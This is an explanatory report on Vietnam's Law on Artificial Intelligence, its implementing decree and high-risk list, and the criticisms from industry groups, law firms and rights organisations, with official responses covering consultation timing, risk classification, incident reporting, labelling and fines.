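# Criticisms of Vietnam's AI legislation and the official responses

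## What do Vietnam's AI laws require, and who has criticised them?

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15, the AI Law) sets general rules for developing, supplying and using AI systems. Vietnam's National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk, with the heaviest duties for the highest level, and makes the Ministry of Science and Technology, which drafted it, the lead regulator. In *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, Le (2026) calls Vietnam the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in effect. During 2026 the Government added an implementing decree and a list of high-risk systems. Trade associations, Vietnamese companies, lawyers, legislators and human rights groups have criticised these rules or the wider legal system.

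### How Vietnamese rules are layered

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Promulgation of Legal Documents* (2025) lists the types of Vietnamese legislation in order. Laws, which the National Assembly passes, rank below the Constitution. The Government, meaning the cabinet as a body, then issues decrees to fill in whatever a law has assigned to it. Decisions of the Prime Minister come next and settle further matters that a law or decree has delegated, and ministers can add circulars.

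An agency drafting a law must ordinarily post the draft on its website for at least 20 days and respond publicly to the comments it receives. The statute that sets these rules lets the Government set the procedure for decrees and Prime Minister's decisions itself. Whoever issued a document can also amend it, so the Prime Minister can revise a list without going back to the legislature.

This matters because the AI Law is a framework law, which states general rules and leaves the details to the lower layers. The international law firm Baker McKenzie uses that term, and the text supports it. Of the law's 35 articles, 18 require the Government to supply detailed rules, including six of the seven in the chapter on risk. For example, the law requires providers to mark AI-generated video, but the Government decides what counts as an adequate mark. VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development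 fund* describes an official plan under which two decrees, a list of high-risk systems, a list of datasets and an ethics framework had yet to be issued.

Nguyen Duc Lam, an adviser at the Institute of Policy Studies in Hanoi, told Le that the breadth was deliberate. The Prime Minister is to update the high-risk criteria every year so that the rules keep up with the technology, though Lam doubted that they could.

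### From the first AI chapter to the end of the transition periods

Vietnam's first statutory rules on AI were one chapter of the Digital Technology Industry Law. The National Assembly enacted the law on 14 June 2025, according to The World and Vietnam Report's *Proactively shaping the rules in the digital era*. When the law came into force on 1 January 2026, the Assembly had already voted to repeal the AI chapter, which applied for two months.

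The ministry drafted its replacement in about three months, by Le's account, and took public comments until 20 October 2025. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025) summarises a draft that was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, with the prohibitions applying 12 months later and the high-risk duties 18 months later. The wording changed during the consultation. Version 2.0, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 6 October. Version 5.0, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), followed four days later and extended state management to AI activities that affect users or organisations in Vietnam, wherever they take place. The final law omits this wording.

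On 17 November the Minister of Science and Technology, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented the draft to the National Assembly Standing Committee, the Assembly's permanent leadership, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*. The online newspaper VietNamNet described one draft that had a category for systems with "unacceptable" risk. The law that passed on 10 December replaced this category with a separate list of prohibited acts, including systematic deception with simulated people or events and the exploitation of vulnerable groups.

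The AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026 without its main implementing rules. The Government issued those rules, Decree No. 142/2026/ND-CP (Decree 142), on 30 April, and they applied from 1 May. According to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026), the final text came out on 7 May. The Prime Minister of Vietnam issued the list of high-risk systems on 30 June in *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) (Decision 33), with effect from 15 August. It names 46 systems, which span six sectors according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

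Two deadlines remain. Under Article 35 of the AI Law, providers and deployers of systems already running on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if the system is in health care, education or finance. Article 35 gives no such period to systems launched later. Decision 33 does give one, but only for systems on its list:

- Listed systems running before 15 August 2026 get the same two deadlines.
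- Listed systems that start within six months of that date have until 1 March 2027, whatever their sector. For a system launched in mid-February 2027, that leaves about two weeks.

In the meantime, existing systems may keep operating, but the authorities can order a suspension if they find a risk of serious harm.

### What the AI Law requires

The Government's news portal (VGP) has published a full English translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only the Vietnamese original is legally binding, and translations differ on important points.

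The law covers Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals involved in AI activities in Vietnam, from research to everyday use. It excludes activities "dedicated solely" to national defence, security and cryptographic purposes. On a plain reading, "solely" means the law still covers a system with both police and civilian uses. The October drafts also exempted in-house research and testing, but the final article on scope does not.

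The law assigns duties by role. A *developer* designs, builds, trains or fine-tunes a system and has direct control over its methods, data or parameters. A *provider* puts a system on the market or into use under its own name or brand, regardless of who built it. A *deployer* uses a system in professional or commercial work; private use does not count. If a hospital buys diagnostic software, the company whose brand is on the product is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, the doctor using the software is a *user*, and the patient is an *affected person*, the law's term for anyone whose rights, health or property the system affects. One firm can hold several of these roles at once.

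The other requirements depend on a system's risk classification, which providers carry out themselves before launch. According to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*, Decree 142 applies classification to AI systems, and to a model only where it forms part of a particular system. The provider of a chatbot therefore classifies the chatbot, but the underlying language model needs no separate classification.

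| Risk level | What falls under it | Before launch | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Systems that can significantly harm life, health, lawful rights, public interests or national security, as named on the Prime Minister's list | Classification dossier, notification to the ministry, conformity assessment | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight; periodic inspections |
| Medium | Systems that may confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or its output | Classification dossier and notification to the ministry | Transparency; explanations to authorities on request; monitoring through reports, samples or independent assessment |
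| Low | All other systems | Self-classification only | Explanations where there are signs of a violation or of harm to others' rights; checks after incidents or complaints, or where safety requires |

The dossier sets out the system's purpose, setting, affected users, main input data and risk controls. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that a provider gives notification under Decree 142 by filing a self-declaration through a national online portal. The portal automatically returns an identification code and a confirmation, so the provider does not wait for a licence. In early June 2026, however, the portal had not opened, and the Government had announced no formal alternative. A provider unsure of the right level may ask the ministry for guidance. If inspectors later find a wrong or dishonest classification, the authorities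 can demand a new one or suspend the system.

English translations differ on whether deployers must adopt the provider's classification. In the VGP text, they "shall inherit" it; in another translation, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they "may" do so. In both versions, a deployer that changes a system in a way that raises its risk must work with the provider to reclassify it.

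High-risk systems must also undergo a *conformity assessment*, a check that they meet the law's requirements. A registered or recognised outside body must assess any system that the Prime Minister marks for mandatory certification. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves or hire such a body. Providers must also keep technical records, govern their training data and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. They must explain to the authorities in functional terms how the system works, but need not disclose source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. Foreign providers of high-risk systems also need a local contact point.

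Some duties apply at every risk level. Users must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images and video. Deployers must visibly label content that imitates real people or recreates real events, though the requirements are less strict for films and art. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' summary of Decree 142, providers and deployers must file a preliminary report on a serious incident within 72 hours in urgent cases and five working days in others. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer compensates the victim and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer.

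To promote AI, the law also sets up a national AI development fund and supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes, and it provides for helping small firms with the cost of conformity assessment.

### Who the critics are, and who could comment

The most persistent documented critic is BSA, the Business Software Alliance, a global trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. BSA (2026) lists Adobe, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Salesforce among its members. Before the AI Law existed, BSA commented on drafts of the Digital Technology Industry Law in September 2024 and April 2025, and met with the ministry in Hanoi in March 2025. It then commented on the draft AI Law in October 2025 and on the draft decree and high-risk list in February 2026. In May 2026 it joined AmCham Hanoi, the US Chamber of Commerce and two other American business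 groups in a letter to the Prime Minister, BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026).

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) in Washington represents large internet and technology firms, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Amazon's cloud arm also belongs to BSA, so the two associations are not wholly independent. CCIA (2026) asked for an 18-month delay, mainly objecting to haste, but in the same statement thanked Vietnam for its "close consultation with industry".

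The European Chamber of Commerce in Vietnam (EuroCham), which represents European businesses, wanted the draft to be stricter in some respects. At an official workshop on 15 October 2025, it objected that the exemption for products not yet on the market could leave a legal gap. It also asked for specific protection for children, new duties for users and a clearer definition of high risk.

Domestic business was more closely involved in the process. The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI) organised that workshop with the ministry and the National Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment. According to the state news agency VNA, VCCI's legal director, Dau Anh Tuan, praised the drafters' open-mindedness and called for simpler procedures and clearly defined liability. Tran Vu Ha Minh of FPT Software, part of one of Vietnam's largest technology groups, wanted detailed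 standards for high-risk projects so that companies could proceed without legal doubt. Le reports that local companies feared delay and paperwork, especially for startups.

Law firms also criticise the law, but they write for clients who need to know what to do. Baker McKenzie's complaint of "discrepancies and vague issues" appears in a summary of the law, not in a petition. Legislators have a formal role, as National Assembly committees examine a bill before the vote and the Standing Committee can propose postponing it if important questions need more time.

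The National Assembly of Vietnam's statute on lawmaking formally gives organisations and individuals the right to comment on drafts. It reserves a separate procedure, "social criticism", for socio-political organisations and the Vietnam Fatherland Front, the umbrella body for officially approved mass organisations. It also makes the leadership of the Communist Party the first principle of all lawmaking.

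In practice, a narrower group took part. Le lists AI companies, industry groups, research institutes and international experts and organisations among those consulted, and VNA adds scholars, lawyers and journalists at the October workshop. Neither mentions a human rights group. A right to comment is also less useful to people who risk prison for criticism. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Vietnam* (2026) describes long sentences for civil society activists and advocates of free speech online, and Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Vietnam 2025* reports that the authorities use vague criminal provisions against dissent.

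Critics of state control therefore tend to publish from outside the process, and often from outside the country. The Vietnamese Magazine, which published *National Assembly Pushes Through Record Number of Laws* (2025), is run by Legal Initiatives for Vietnam, a non-profit with offices in California and Taipei. The 88 Project, which works on human rights and free speech in Vietnam, attacked an earlier decree on social media, according to CBS News' *Vietnam's "Decree 147" crackdown on social media*. Much of these groups' writing is about the laws and police powers surrounding the AI Law more than the AI Law itself.

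## Was the legislation written too quickly and too vaguely?

Both complaints are largely about timing. Much of the vagueness critics saw in the AI Law arose because the Government had not yet written the implementing rules. When the Government issued those rules, companies had little time to read them.

### The consultation of October 2025

The ministry spent roughly three months drafting the law, and the public saw the text for only part of that time. Lexcomm Vietnam's *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a law firm's comments on the bill, dates the first public draft to 29 September 2025. Comments closed 21 days later, on 20 October, so the ministry seems to have met the ordinary 20-day minimum for a law. But it issued a new draft on 10 October, during the comment period, which left ten days to comment on that version, though Lexcomm Vietnam finished its comments in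 three days.

Some participants may have been working from different texts. Trần's *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, written for FPT Software, refers to the 10 October draft but puts self-classification in Article 13 and the high-risk list in Article 14, while that draft has them in Articles 11 and 15. The official review also overlapped with the consultation. The Ministry of Justice (Bộ Tư pháp) appraisal of the bill, *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 18 October, two days before comments closed.

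The bill then shrank from at least 56 articles in the October draft (Lexcomm Vietnam comments on an Article 56) to 36 in the version before the full National Assembly on 21 November. Nineteen days later, the Assembly passed a law of 35 articles that no longer contained much of what people had commented on in October.

### Six days for the implementing rules

The next consultation was shorter. On 12 February 2026, BSA complained to the science and justice ministries that six days, including a weekend, was not enough to analyse both the draft decree and the draft list of high-risk systems. BSA's English summary, *Vietnam* (2026), calls this an "extremely short consultation period". The opening date is uncertain because BSA dates the drafts to 4 February, while Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives 9 February as the start of the consultation. Six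 days may not have broken a rule, because the 20-day minimum is for laws.

BSA also thought the documents looked rushed. The drafts gave 1 March as their effective date, 17 days after BSA's letter. The decree came about two months after that date and the list about four months after. Nothing on record connects the delay to BSA's complaint.

Two days before the law took effect, CCIA also asked for an 18-month moratorium, particularly on certification and enforcement. It argued that the implementing rules were unfinished and that Vietnam still had to build its capacity to assess AI systems. By comparison, it said, the European Union had an 18-month moratorium on enforcement and South Korea had a 12-month one.

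That comparison leaves out the transition periods of 12 to 18 months that Vietnam's law gave to systems already in use, though new systems had none. CCIA's point about assessment capacity was stronger. VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026), a law firm's guide from mid-May, warned that it was still unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out conformity assessments.

Vietnam did not adopt the moratorium. In their May letter to the Prime Minister, BSA and four other American business groups asked for a transition period of 18 to 24 months for new systems, starting on the law's effective date. They also asked the Government to "reinstate" an exemption from penalties for first violations during the transition, which implies that an earlier draft had contained one. Decision 33 later gave new systems a shorter period, but only if they were on the list.

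### Did Decree 142 take effect before its publication?

The legislation was probably written too quickly and too vaguely, though the evidence is thin. The Government issued the decree on 30 April 2026 and it took effect the next day, but MLex reports that the final text came out only on 7 May. If so, the decree was in force for six days before companies could read the final version. Digital Policy Alert records the signature and the effective date but no publication date. Even if the text was available at once, companies had one day's notice.

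This mattered most for labelling. VCI Legal reads the duty to label realistic imitations of people and events as binding from the law's first day in force, with no grace period.

The deadline for existing systems was even harder to meet. According to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, organisations with such systems had 60 days from 1 May to file a notice and a transition plan through the national AI portal. But Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the portal was still closed in early June. The Prime Minister issued the list of high-risk systems only on 30 June, as the 60 days ran out, so companies had to plan their transition before they knew for certain which systems would be high-risk.

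### Lexcomm's objections to the October bans

In its comments, Lexcomm Vietnam named the phrases it found unclear. It mainly criticized Article 14 of the 10 October draft, which banned several kinds of AI system outright. The table compares that article with Article 7 of the final law.

| Subject | National Assembly of Vietnam, draft of 10 October 2025 | National Assembly of Vietnam, law as passed |
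|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deliberate manipulation that removes a person's autonomy and leads to physical or mental harm | Deliberate and systematic deception or manipulation using fake or simulated real people or events, with serious harm to lawful rights and interests |
| Social credit scoring | Scoring of individuals by state bodies or companies that leads to adverse or unfair treatment in unrelated social settings | No express ban |
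| Vulnerable people | Exploiting age, disability or social and economic circumstances to steer behaviour towards harm to the person or others | Exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, including children, older people, disabled people and ethnic minorities, to harm them or others |
| Facial recognition databases | Building or using large databases through unlawful, untargeted collection of face images | No express ban, but a general ban on using data in breach of data, privacy, intellectual property or cybersecurity law |

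Lexcomm Vietnam argued that the draft had no criteria for deciding when a person had lost their autonomy or what kind and degree of physical or mental harm counted. Developers might therefore avoid lawful products, such as an app that nudges people to exercise, for fear that influencing users' behaviour would count as taking away their autonomy.

The final law drops both phrases. It also narrows the ban to the use of fake or simulated real people and events, which gives developers something more concrete to check. But it does not define "systematic" or "serious harm", so some of the vagueness remains. Manipulation that uses no fake person or event is not banned unless it exploits a vulnerable group or breaks another law.

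Lexcomm Vietnam objected that the draft banned social credit scoring when Vietnamese law had no definition of the term, and suggested adding a definition or choosing different wording. The objection was only partly fair, because the draft did describe the result the ban was meant to prevent. The Assembly passed the law without the ban, which removed the unclear term but also the explicit protection against this use of AI by the state. Lexcomm Vietnam also called the phrase "harm to themselves or others" vague, and the law keeps that phrase almost unchanged.

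Three of the firm's smaller points also match later changes:

- The October draft gave duties to an "importer" without defining one. Article 10 of the final law gives the duty to classify a system to the provider alone.
- The first draft had told the Government to set the form of AI labels. The October draft dropped that instruction, and Lexcomm Vietnam asked who would now decide. Article 11 of the final law restores it.
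- The draft let people affected by a high-risk system's decision request an explanation, and the firm asked how and by when they would get one. The law instead requires providers and deployers to give users and affected people public information on how the system works. That is easier to administer, but it tells a rejected loan applicant little about why the bank said no.

No official document attributes these changes to Lexcomm Vietnam.

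### From undefined terms to a list

The other criticisms of October 2025 concerned risk levels. EuroCham asked for clearer definitions of high risk and clearer classification methods. Trần pointed out that the draft required "self-classification" and a "technical dossier" without defining either, and worried that providers would judge similar systems differently. Trần also wanted a date for the high-risk list, and a transition of perhaps 12 to 18 months for systems already in use when the classification criteria came out. The law's transition periods are also 12 to 18 months, but they run from 1 March 2026, before the Government had issued the criteria.

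After the law passed, Baker McKenzie found discrepancies, although many of the law's terms resemble those in the EU's AI Act. The firm named five matters that still needed rules: risk criteria, labelling, the threshold for reporting incidents, conformity assessment and the local presence of foreign providers. Domestic commentators partly agreed. In Lao Động's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation*, Tran Van Tri of the legal website LuatVietnam called for more specific guidance on labelling, intellectual property and liability.

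Decree 142 clarified some of these points more than others. According to Viet An Law, it lists four exemptions from visible labelling, such as for material that stays inside an organisation. It also lists the consequences that make an incident serious, including death, severe harm to health and "significant property damage", though Viet An Law's summary gives no figure for the property damage. Tilleke & Gibbins reported in June that guidance on conformity assessment methods was still to come, and that the decree had not clarified when a foreign provider needs a commercial presence or representative.

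The rules became most precise on risk classification. Under Decree 142, a system is medium-risk if it is not on the Prime Minister's list but can still confuse, influence or manipulate users who do not recognise AI or its output. Viet An Law mentions exceptions for tools that only make technical edits, without creating new content or changing who appears in the material, and for systems that provide nothing to the public, even through another company's platform. Tilleke & Gibbins adds office-support tools and AI in games, films and art. A shop's chatbot that customers could mistake for a member of staff is therefore medium-risk, but the same software is normally low-risk if employees use it only to draft internal memos.

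It is less clear whether a chatbot that announces it is an AI system still counts as medium-risk. If the announcement prevents confusion, the chatbot no longer seems to meet the test. But the law also requires medium-risk systems to make such announcements, which suggests that they remain in the category after doing so. The October draft had an exception for cases where the use of AI was obvious from the context, but the final law's definition omits it. In their May letter, the American business groups asked the Government to treat medium-risk systems as low-risk once companies had met the transparency and labelling duties, so the decree probably had not made the answer clear.

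### The 46 high-risk systems

*Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (Tilleke & Gibbins, 2026) stresses that only systems named in Decision 33 carry the heaviest duties. Most of the 46 named systems are in transport. *List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems promulgated* (Nguyen, 2026) counts 31 transport systems and describes the other sectors. The figure for ethnicity and religion is 46 minus the counts for all the other sectors.

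| Sector | Systems | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Highly autonomous vehicles; road and rail signals; control of critical infrastructure |
| Ethnicity and religion | 7 | Ranking applicants for ethnic policies; deciding registrations; inferring a person's ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes |
| Education | 3 | Automatic testing and ranking; monitoring of learners' behaviour; self-study content from uncontrolled data sources |
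| Health care | 2 | Surgical assistance and surgical robots; automatically controlled medical equipment |
| Banking | 2 | Automatic electronic transactions; automatic credit decisions |
| Litigation | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |

The list resolves many of the questions EuroCham and Trần had raised. It also follows Lexcomm Vietnam's advice to name particular uses within each sector, as an annex to the EU's AI Act does. Hospitals, for example, can see that surgical robots are on the list. There are no separate headings for recruitment or policing.

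Some of the uncertainty is now in the entries. Tilleke & Gibbins explains that many systems count as high-risk only if their output is the sole basis for a decision, without meaningful human review. A bank's software is covered if it rejects loan applications by itself. If an employee confirms each rejection in a few seconds, whether the software is covered depends on what counts as "meaningful" review.

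The American groups had wanted the Government to remove numerical triggers from the draft list, such as numbers of users or amounts of computing power, because these are a poor measure of what a system can do. Neither Tilleke & Gibbins nor Nguyen reports such figures in the final list, though the biometric entry still has a "large-scale" condition. The groups also argued that systems which only support human decisions should not usually be high-risk, and the sole-basis condition partly meets this objection.

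The groups wrote that publishing the list "without a guaranteed public consultation period" created uncertainty. There had been a consultation in February, the one BSA objected to, and VCI Legal reported on 12 May that the Government was still consulting on the list. But the groups had no guaranteed period with enough time to respond. The Prime Minister issued the list 41 days after their letter. They had also asked for public consultation on future updates, and there is no sign that the Government has promised it.

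### The dispute over general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, is hard to place in a list of particular uses, and the October draft covered it separately. Developers and providers of general-purpose models would have had to assess risks, keep technical records and give information to companies building on their models. They would have had extra duties for models posing "systemic risk", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. A model could fall into that category because of its impact, because it crossed a technical threshold such as computing capacity, or because a national AI committee designated it. The authorities could have ordered a dangerous model off the Vietnamese market.

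The final law's chapter on risk contains none of this. By contrast, the National Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment, which examined the bill in November, wanted the law to cover intermediaries and to prevent risks from platform providers and foundation models, the large models on which other systems are built.

Industry feared that general-purpose AI would end up in the high-risk category anyway. In May 2026 BSA and the other American groups asked the Government to exclude it from "default high-risk classification" and to apply the high-risk duties only where someone designs and deploys a system for a listed purpose. They also opposed treating general-purpose AI as medium-risk by default.

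Decree 142 had already dealt with part of this by requiring providers to classify systems rather than stand-alone models, as index.vn reports. Decision 33 then settled most of the high-risk question in the industry's favour. None of the entries that Nguyen and Tilleke & Gibbins describe covers a general-purpose chatbot as such. A study app built on a language model might fall under the entry on providing educational content from "uncontrolled data sources", depending on how the authorities read that phrase. A general assistant could also become high-risk if a school adapted it to grade and rank pupils automatically.

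The request about medium risk has not succeeded. A public chatbot or image generator can easily meet the decree's test for medium risk, whatever else the underlying model can do. This is defensible because the category covers the risk of people failing to recognise AI, and a general-purpose chatbot can mislead them as easily as a specialised one.

### The case for a framework law

Officials have defended the open wording as deliberate. The Government (Chính phủ) sent the bill to the Assembly with its formal submission of 7 November, *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025). Two weeks later, the Minister of Science and Technology, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented the bill and described it as a framework law, flexible enough to keep pace with rapid technological change while balancing control with the promotion of AI.

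The committee's chairwoman, Nguyen Thanh Hai, accepted that approach as appropriate in practice. But she warned that AI was developing so fast that the law would foreseeably need amending within a short time. Some people who gave the committee their opinions went further and suggested that each specialised field might eventually need its own chapter on AI.

Vietnam's experience gives the minister's argument some support, since its first statutory rules on AI lasted only two months. A Prime Minister's decision is much easier to revise than a law, and a list of 31 kinds of transport system will probably need revision as vehicles change. The need for flexibility explains why the list is in a separate decision, but it doesn't explain why the law took effect five and a half months before the decision did.

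During those months the heaviest duties applied to no system, because a system is high-risk only if it is on the list. This spared companies an immediate burden and weakens the claim that they had to comply with high-risk rules overnight. But patients and borrowers went without the protection those duties were meant to give, and a bank developing credit software could not be sure whether it would need a conformity assessment.

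More rules are likely even if the Assembly does not amend the law. Article 6 requires the Government and ministries to set detailed safety and risk requirements for AI in the sectors they manage. These requirements could clarify terms such as "uncontrolled data sources", but a company selling one product to schools, hospitals and banks may have to follow rules from several authorities.

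## Does compliance cost too much, especially for foreign companies?

Before passing the AI Law, Vietnam dropped the proposals that most worried foreign companies. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about details, such as whether a company has 24 or 72 hours to report a serious incident.

### The redraft of November 2025

On 20 October 2025, BSA asked the ministry to remove requirements to keep data inside Vietnam (data localisation) and to focus the law's duties on high-risk systems. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* warned that the draft's emphasis on national autonomy in infrastructure and data could create hurdles for foreign providers that rely on global datasets.

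A new draft came out in November, after a National Assembly discussion. Judging by the headline of MLex's *Vietnam removes data localization requirements in new draft AI law*, it met BSA's first request. According to MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*, it also dropped registration for foreign providers and cut the duties on general-purpose models, but introduced fines of up to 2% of global revenue.

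| Change in the November redraft | Position in the AI Law as passed |
|---|---|
| No data localisation | Kept, with a possible exception for important applications in essential sectors |
| No registration for foreign providers | Kept, but foreign providers of high-risk systems need a local contact point |
| Fewer duties on general-purpose models | Kept; the chapter on risk has no special duties for them |
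| Fines of up to 2% of global revenue | Dropped; the Government sets fines by decree |

The possible exception is Article 16 of the National Assembly's final text. The Prime Minister can list important AI applications in essential sectors that must run on "national AI infrastructure", which includes privately funded facilities. A foreign company that hosts such an application abroad might have to move it. Data localisation under the Cybersecurity Law is a separate question.

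No official document credits BSA with any of these changes.

### A contact in Vietnam

The draft decree of February 2026 was stricter on foreign providers than the AI Law itself. Under Article 14 of the law, a foreign provider needs a legal contact point in Vietnam only if its system is high-risk, and a commercial presence or authorised representative there if the system also needs certification by an outside body. Article 17.5 of the draft required a contact point from every provider with a "foreign element", so that someone in Vietnam would answer the authorities' questions.

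BSA objected that the draft did not explain "foreign element" and seemed to apply the rule regardless of risk. Under that wording, even a Vietnamese startup with a foreign investor might have been unsure whether the rule covered it. BSA wanted the ministry to delete the rule, or at least limit it to deployers of high-risk systems with substantial operations in Vietnam. It argued that deployers know how customers use a system and what they complain about.

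Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology opened consultation on Decree No. 2026/ND-CP* (2026) marks the draft's local operations requirement as "rejected" on 30 April, the day the decree was signed. The law's narrower rule still applies and the duty still rests on providers, which is close to BSA's second choice. BSA could have made the stronger argument that the draft decree would have extended a duty the Assembly had confined to high-risk systems.

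The change matters most to small foreign companies. A large one with an office in Hanoi already has someone to answer the authorities.

### Notification before launch

BSA acknowledged that companies had only to notify the ministry of a system's risk level, not seek its approval. But it argued that the notification was not simple to prepare, and that companies would probably launch products later in Vietnam than in countries without such a requirement. It asked that companies have at least five working days after launch to notify the ministry.

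Decree 142 still requires notification before launch. Article 10 of the law sets that timing, so only the National Assembly could have granted BSA's request.

The decree reduces the paperwork. Tilleke & Gibbins reports that the decree recognises equivalent international standards for technical documentation. If a system uses personal data, the provider can reuse the impact assessment it prepared under data protection law. VCI Legal says providers may send the information automatically from their own software instead of filling in forms, which should help companies with many products.

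Providers classify their own AI systems, so they don't have to wait for official approval, but they bear the risk of error. *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a newspaper article by Nam Dương, explains that Article 6 of the decree makes the provider legally responsible for the accuracy and truthfulness of its classification. A cautious company may therefore pay a lawyer to confirm that its product is low-risk, even though a low-risk product needs no notification.

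Companies also worry about trade secrets. The law protects source code and model parameters, and Tilleke & Gibbins reports that the decree generally protects raw training data too. During inspections, however, Article 28 of the law obliges companies to hand over technical files, logs and training data that inspectors need to find the cause of a violation or incident, subject to data and intellectual property law. Article 31 requires officials to keep source code and algorithms confidential, which suggests they may sometimes receive them.

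### Reporting serious incidents

The draft decree gave companies 24 hours from discovery to file a preliminary report on a serious incident involving a high-risk system, and 72 hours for a medium-risk one. BSA said 24 hours was too short and could interfere with internal investigations and repairs. A company also needs time to work out whether an event meets the definition of a serious incident. BSA asked for at least 72 hours for high-risk systems and no reporting duty for medium-risk ones.

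The final decree sets deadlines of 72 hours or five working days for reporting incidents, depending on urgency rather than risk level. *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (Irie, Nguyen and Oikawa, 2026) explains that the 72-hour deadline is for incidents that are both urgent and uncontrolled. A follow-up report is due within 15 days, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. For high-risk systems, the shortest deadline is now three times as long as in the draft. For medium-risk systems, it is still 72 hours, but less urgent incidents have more time.

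BSA did not get the exemption for medium-risk systems. It had argued that the law requires incident reports only for high-risk systems, but that reading is doubtful. The articles BSA cited do mention incident duties more explicitly for high-risk systems, but Article 12 requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of a serious incident in an AI system and does not limit this duty by risk level.

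The draft also required both the provider and the deployer to report incidents. BSA called this duplication and wanted only deployers to report, because they know the circumstances best. According to Irie and colleagues, the final decree instead requires the provider to report, and the deployer only if nobody can reach the provider. Tilleke & Gibbins says the duty falls on both. Irie and colleagues' reading fits Article 12 better, since the article requires providers to notify the authorities and deployers to record the incident, give prompt notice of it and help resolve it.

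BSA's proposal would have moved work from its members, many of which are providers, to their customers. This makes some sense, because a hospital will usually learn of an injured patient before the software company does. But the provider can see whether the same fault has occurred in other hospitals, and is usually the one that can fix it.

One incident may still require several reports because, as Tilleke & Gibbins notes, companies must also meet any reporting duties under cybersecurity, data protection or sector rules.

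### Invisible marks and visible labels

Article 18.1 of the draft decree required providers to mark AI-generated audio, images and video with a watermark or technical equivalent that ordinary editing could not easily remove. BSA supported machine-readable marks in principle and recommended the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which attaches to a file a record of how it was made and edited. BSA also asked the ministry to state that the requirement did not cover text or software code, which are technically difficult to mark.

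The law had largely settled that point, because its rule on machine-readable marks lists only audio, images and video. A deployer that publishes AI-written text must still disclose that AI produced it if the text could mislead people about whether an event or person is real. The final decree counts metadata and digital signatures as marks, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, so companies that already use C2PA probably have little to change. In their May 2026 letter, BSA and the other American groups still wanted the Government to recognise C2PA by name and to adjust the marking duty to a company's technical and financial capacity.

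Visible labels were more contentious. In February BSA asked the ministry to delete them from Article 18.1. It argued that people can easily remove such labels and may wrongly trust anything without one. The May letter added that users would tire of seeing the labels and proposed invisible marks instead. It also asked for an exemption for content that was obviously AI-generated.

Visible labels remained, though MLex reports that deployers can choose how to display them. The industry's objections are reasonable arguments against relying on visible labels alone. But an invisible watermark does not help someone who sees a fake video of a politician and has no software to detect the mark. Requiring both visible labels and watermarks makes more sense than requiring either alone, at least for realistic imitations of people and events.

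The American groups also wanted responsibility for labels to rest with "the implementing party or user" who publishes the content, not with providers or deployers. This is confusing because "implementing party" is VCI Legal's translation of the Vietnamese term that others translate as "deployer". The law already gives the labelling duty to deployers, and Article 15 also requires users of medium-risk systems to follow the labelling rules. If the groups meant that a software company should not have to label what its customers publish, the law mostly provides for that.

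### Conformity assessment

The assessment is probably the most expensive duty, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must repeat it after significant changes, so a company that often updates its software may pay more than once.

The American groups asked the Government to let companies meet the high-risk requirements through international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. The AI Law does not guarantee this. Article 32 encourages international cooperation on recognising assessment results but gives companies no right to rely on a foreign certificate. A system may also need a further assessment under Article 13 if Vietnam has technical standards for it, so a surgical robot that has passed tests abroad could need new ones in Vietnam.

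### Fines

The proposed maximum fine of 2% of global revenue would have seriously threatened large companies. A company with revenue of US$1 billion could have been fined up to US$20 million. Article 29 of the final law contains no percentage or other maximum, and requires the Government to set administrative penalties by decree. Baker McKenzie contrasts this with the Personal Data Protection Law, which does set maximum fines.

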